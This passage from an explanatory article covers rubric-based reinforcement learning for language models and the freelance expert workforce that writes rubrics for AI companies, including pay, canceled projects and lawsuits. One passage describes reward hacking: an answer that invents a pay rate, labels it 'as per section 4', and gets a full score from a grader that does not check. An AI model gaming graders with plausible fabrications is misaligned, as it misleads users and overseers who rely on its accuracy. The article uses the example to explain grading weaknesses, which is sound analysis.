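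6. Software turns these decisions into a reward for reinforcement learning.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common formula for the last step:

reward = (weights of the good points present + weights of the faults avoided) / (sum of all weights)

Here every weight counts as a positive number, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1.

In one task from OpenAI's current data collection, a theater needs a spreadsheet for paying local musicians under a union agreement. The rubric and the three answers below are invented. Answer A leaves out overtime, B looks complete but contains a made-up pay rate, and C is only an apology for not being able to make spreadsheets.

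| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the pay rates in the agreement | +5 | Yes | No | No |
| Adds overtime as the agreement requires | +4 | No | Yes | No |
| Calculates totals with formulas | +3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is easy for someone else to fill in | +2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Contains a rate that isn't in the agreement | −6 | No | Yes | No |
| **Points out of 20** | | 16 | 9 | 6 |
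| **Reward** | | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The apology gets six points because it doesn't invent a rate. This does no harm with GRPO, because only how far each score is above or below the group's average matters. The average here is about 0.52, so training makes answers like A more likely and answers like B and C less likely.

Suppose B labels its invented rate "as per section 4", and the grading model doesn't check. B would appear to meet every criterion and score 1.00, ahead of the honest but incomplete A. Training would then reward invented rates with convincing labels. A rubric replaces one overall impression with narrower questions, but a person or model still has to answer them correctly.

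Even so, a rubric includes the reasons for a judgment, which were missing from InstructGPT's rankings. An expert also needs to write it only once, and a model can then use it to grade thousands of attempts.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) aims to reduce the grader's mistakes by using ordinary software to check whatever it can, such as a date or a number, and a model only for the rest. In the theater example, software could detect the formulas, but a model would have to judge whether the layout is easy to use.

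Models can also write the rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used OpenAI models to write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question from a reference answer, because rubrics by human experts were scarce in those fields. The models labeled each criterion "Essential", "Important", "Optional" or "Pitfall". With this method, the expert's knowledge enters through the reference answer, and a model may miss a criterion that the answer meets without making it obvious.

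### Better style, stubborn facts

*Autorubric* (2026) reports a small test with expert-selected criteria. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on 80 percent of a set of 402 prompts, which had an average of 7.4 criteria each, and kept the rest for checking. A Google model did the grading.

The trained model improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, and still missed some about content and facts, much like the imitations of ChatGPT. But a small model is unlikely to gain much knowledge in 50 training steps, and the prompts came from a collection meant to test instruction following. The researchers also had an OpenAI model grade fresh answers and got similar results, but they call this check inconclusive because both the answers and the grader had changed.

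The grading cost about $12. Judging by the size of the training run, that covered about 12,800 answers, so grading an answer on all of its roughly seven criteria cost about a tenth of a cent. In 2023, a single basic judgment by a person cost around $1. At these prices, companies have little reason to pay people for routine ratings, but they do have reason to pay a lot for a rubric that a model will use many times.

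### Project Stagecraft

*Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* (Business Insider, 2026) describes one such effort, drawing on dozens of pages of documents obtained by the publication. Handshake AI, an offshoot of a job site for students and young graduates, runs Project Stagecraft for OpenAI. A contractor told Business Insider that the project had employed about 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers at $50 an hour or more. OpenAI had used about 40 freelancers to train InstructGPT.

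A 439-row spreadsheet listed occupations such as commercial pilots, pharmacists, soil scientists and ranchers. Freelancers invent a person in their own line of work and write a request as if to a colleague, attaching the necessary files and describing what to deliver. The theater payroll task is one of Handshake's examples. According to the training guide, freelancers should not adjust the level of detail to what they think an AI "needs". A pharmacist who writes a pharmacist's request knows what would satisfy it, whereas InstructGPT's annotators had to guess what an unknown customer wanted.

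Handshake reviews each task twice, once using an expert in the field, and OpenAI then reviews it again. According to the guide, the material helps to "map economically relevant tasks and evaluate the model's capabilities". OpenAI may therefore use part of it to test models rather than train them. Neither company answered Business Insider's questions.

OpenAI and Handshake also asked contractors for actual files from their past and current jobs, along with the requests that had led to them, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which relays a WIRED report. OpenAI supplied a tool named "Superstar Scrubbing" to help remove private and confidential information. But the contractor has to decide what is confidential, and a former employer who owns the file may never learn that it was shared.

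### Who does the work and what it pays

Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for *You Could Be Next*. Some write rubrics, others grade those rubrics, and others write ideal answers, called "golden outputs". Some write out every step that led to a golden output in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. Teams of consultants or lawyers spend days producing the emails, meeting notes and forecasts of an imaginary company, which other workers then use as the setting for a model's tasks. Workers thus still write demonstrations, but these have become longer and more specialized, and they usually come with a rubric.

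Many of these workers find their projects through Mercor, which three 19-year-olds founded in 2023 as a hiring platform for engineers. OpenAI and Anthropic have been clients, and investors valued Mercor at $10 billion in 2025. The company told Dzieza that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Scale AI says it has more than 700,000 people with degrees. It also owns Outlier, which Nieman Lab reports has attracted reporters with more than a decade of experience.

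Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, explained in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* why the company can pay some poets $150 an hour. A poet writes a rubric, much as an English professor might for student essays, to teach the model a skill once, and the model then uses that skill with "billions of users".

Advertised hourly rates vary widely. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, a summary of a Bloomberg report, lists $20 to $185 for Mercor's contract roles and a top offer of $1,000 from Surge AI, for startup chief executives and venture capitalists. Handshake's site mentions up to $500. EconoTimes found listings in October 2026 that offered civil rights attorneys up to $400.

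These are the highest hourly rates a company offers, and few people get many hours at them. According to the Bloomberg report, Mercor pays out over $1.5 million a day. If it pays that seven days a week to 30,000 people, they average about $350 a week each. Some earn much more; a playwright told Dzieza of earning $10,000 a month.

### Projects that end overnight

Katya, a pseudonym used by Dzieza, had lost her prospects in content marketing to automation when Mercor hired her to write prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. She enjoyed the work and thought the pay very good. Mercor paused the project after two days and canceled it a few days later. She had been counting on the income for an apartment deposit. A later project was almost the same, but she also had to find prompts that the model failed on, with no extra time and for $8 an hour less.

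Nearly every worker Dzieza spoke with had seen pay fall and demands rise as projects went on. In November 2025, Mercor ended a project for Meta in which about 5,000 people labeled Instagram videos for $21 an hour. It then invited them to a new project that turned out to be the same job at $16 an hour, below the minimum wage in California and several other states. Surge AI's workers call it "the dash of death" when they log in to find an empty list of tasks and no explanation.

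People in the industry told Dzieza that the interruptions follow from how AI companies develop models. A company finds its model weak in chemistry, orders a batch of data from chemists, and stops to see whether the batch helps. It may then want something slightly different, or only organic chemists, or nothing more. A senior employee at a data company said that clients do not keep the suppliers informed either. The workers bear the whole cost of the pauses because they are independent contractors, whom a company does not have to pay while they wait.

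Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, said that project work "can extend, pause, or end at any time" as clients' needs change. She said many complaints came from people who had expected something more like a full-time job.

In the six months before Dzieza's article, workers filed three class actions against Mercor. Surge AI and Scale AI had already faced similar suits, and Scale AI was settling. The workers argue that the companies control them so closely that they are really employees, who would be entitled to benefits such as overtime pay. Mercor's monitoring software, for instance, records what workers do on their computers, and they can lose pay for time it classes as unproductive. Some contractors on Handshake's OpenAI projects told Business Insider that Handshake had accused them of breaking its rules and refused to pay them up to several thousand dollars each. Handshake declined to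 comment on the payments.

Pressure on workers can damage the data, as it did in Kenya in 2023. A retail expert at Mercor had to write requests that a model would fail, and the time she was allowed for each one fell from eight hours to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to make her request too hard for them. She then had another chatbot make the text sound more human. Mercor forbids using chatbots this way because its clients are paying for human expertise.

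The work also gets harder as the models improve. A linguist told Dzieza that he had written three or four rubrics a week for most of a year, each for a question the model couldn't answer. By late 2025, the model was finding the right papers on even the most obscure theories and Indigenous languages he could think of, and he was lucky to finish one rubric a week. His colleagues had the same trouble, and the project ended. When he looked for another project, the listings were for doctors, teachers and human resources managers, and five months later he was still out of work.
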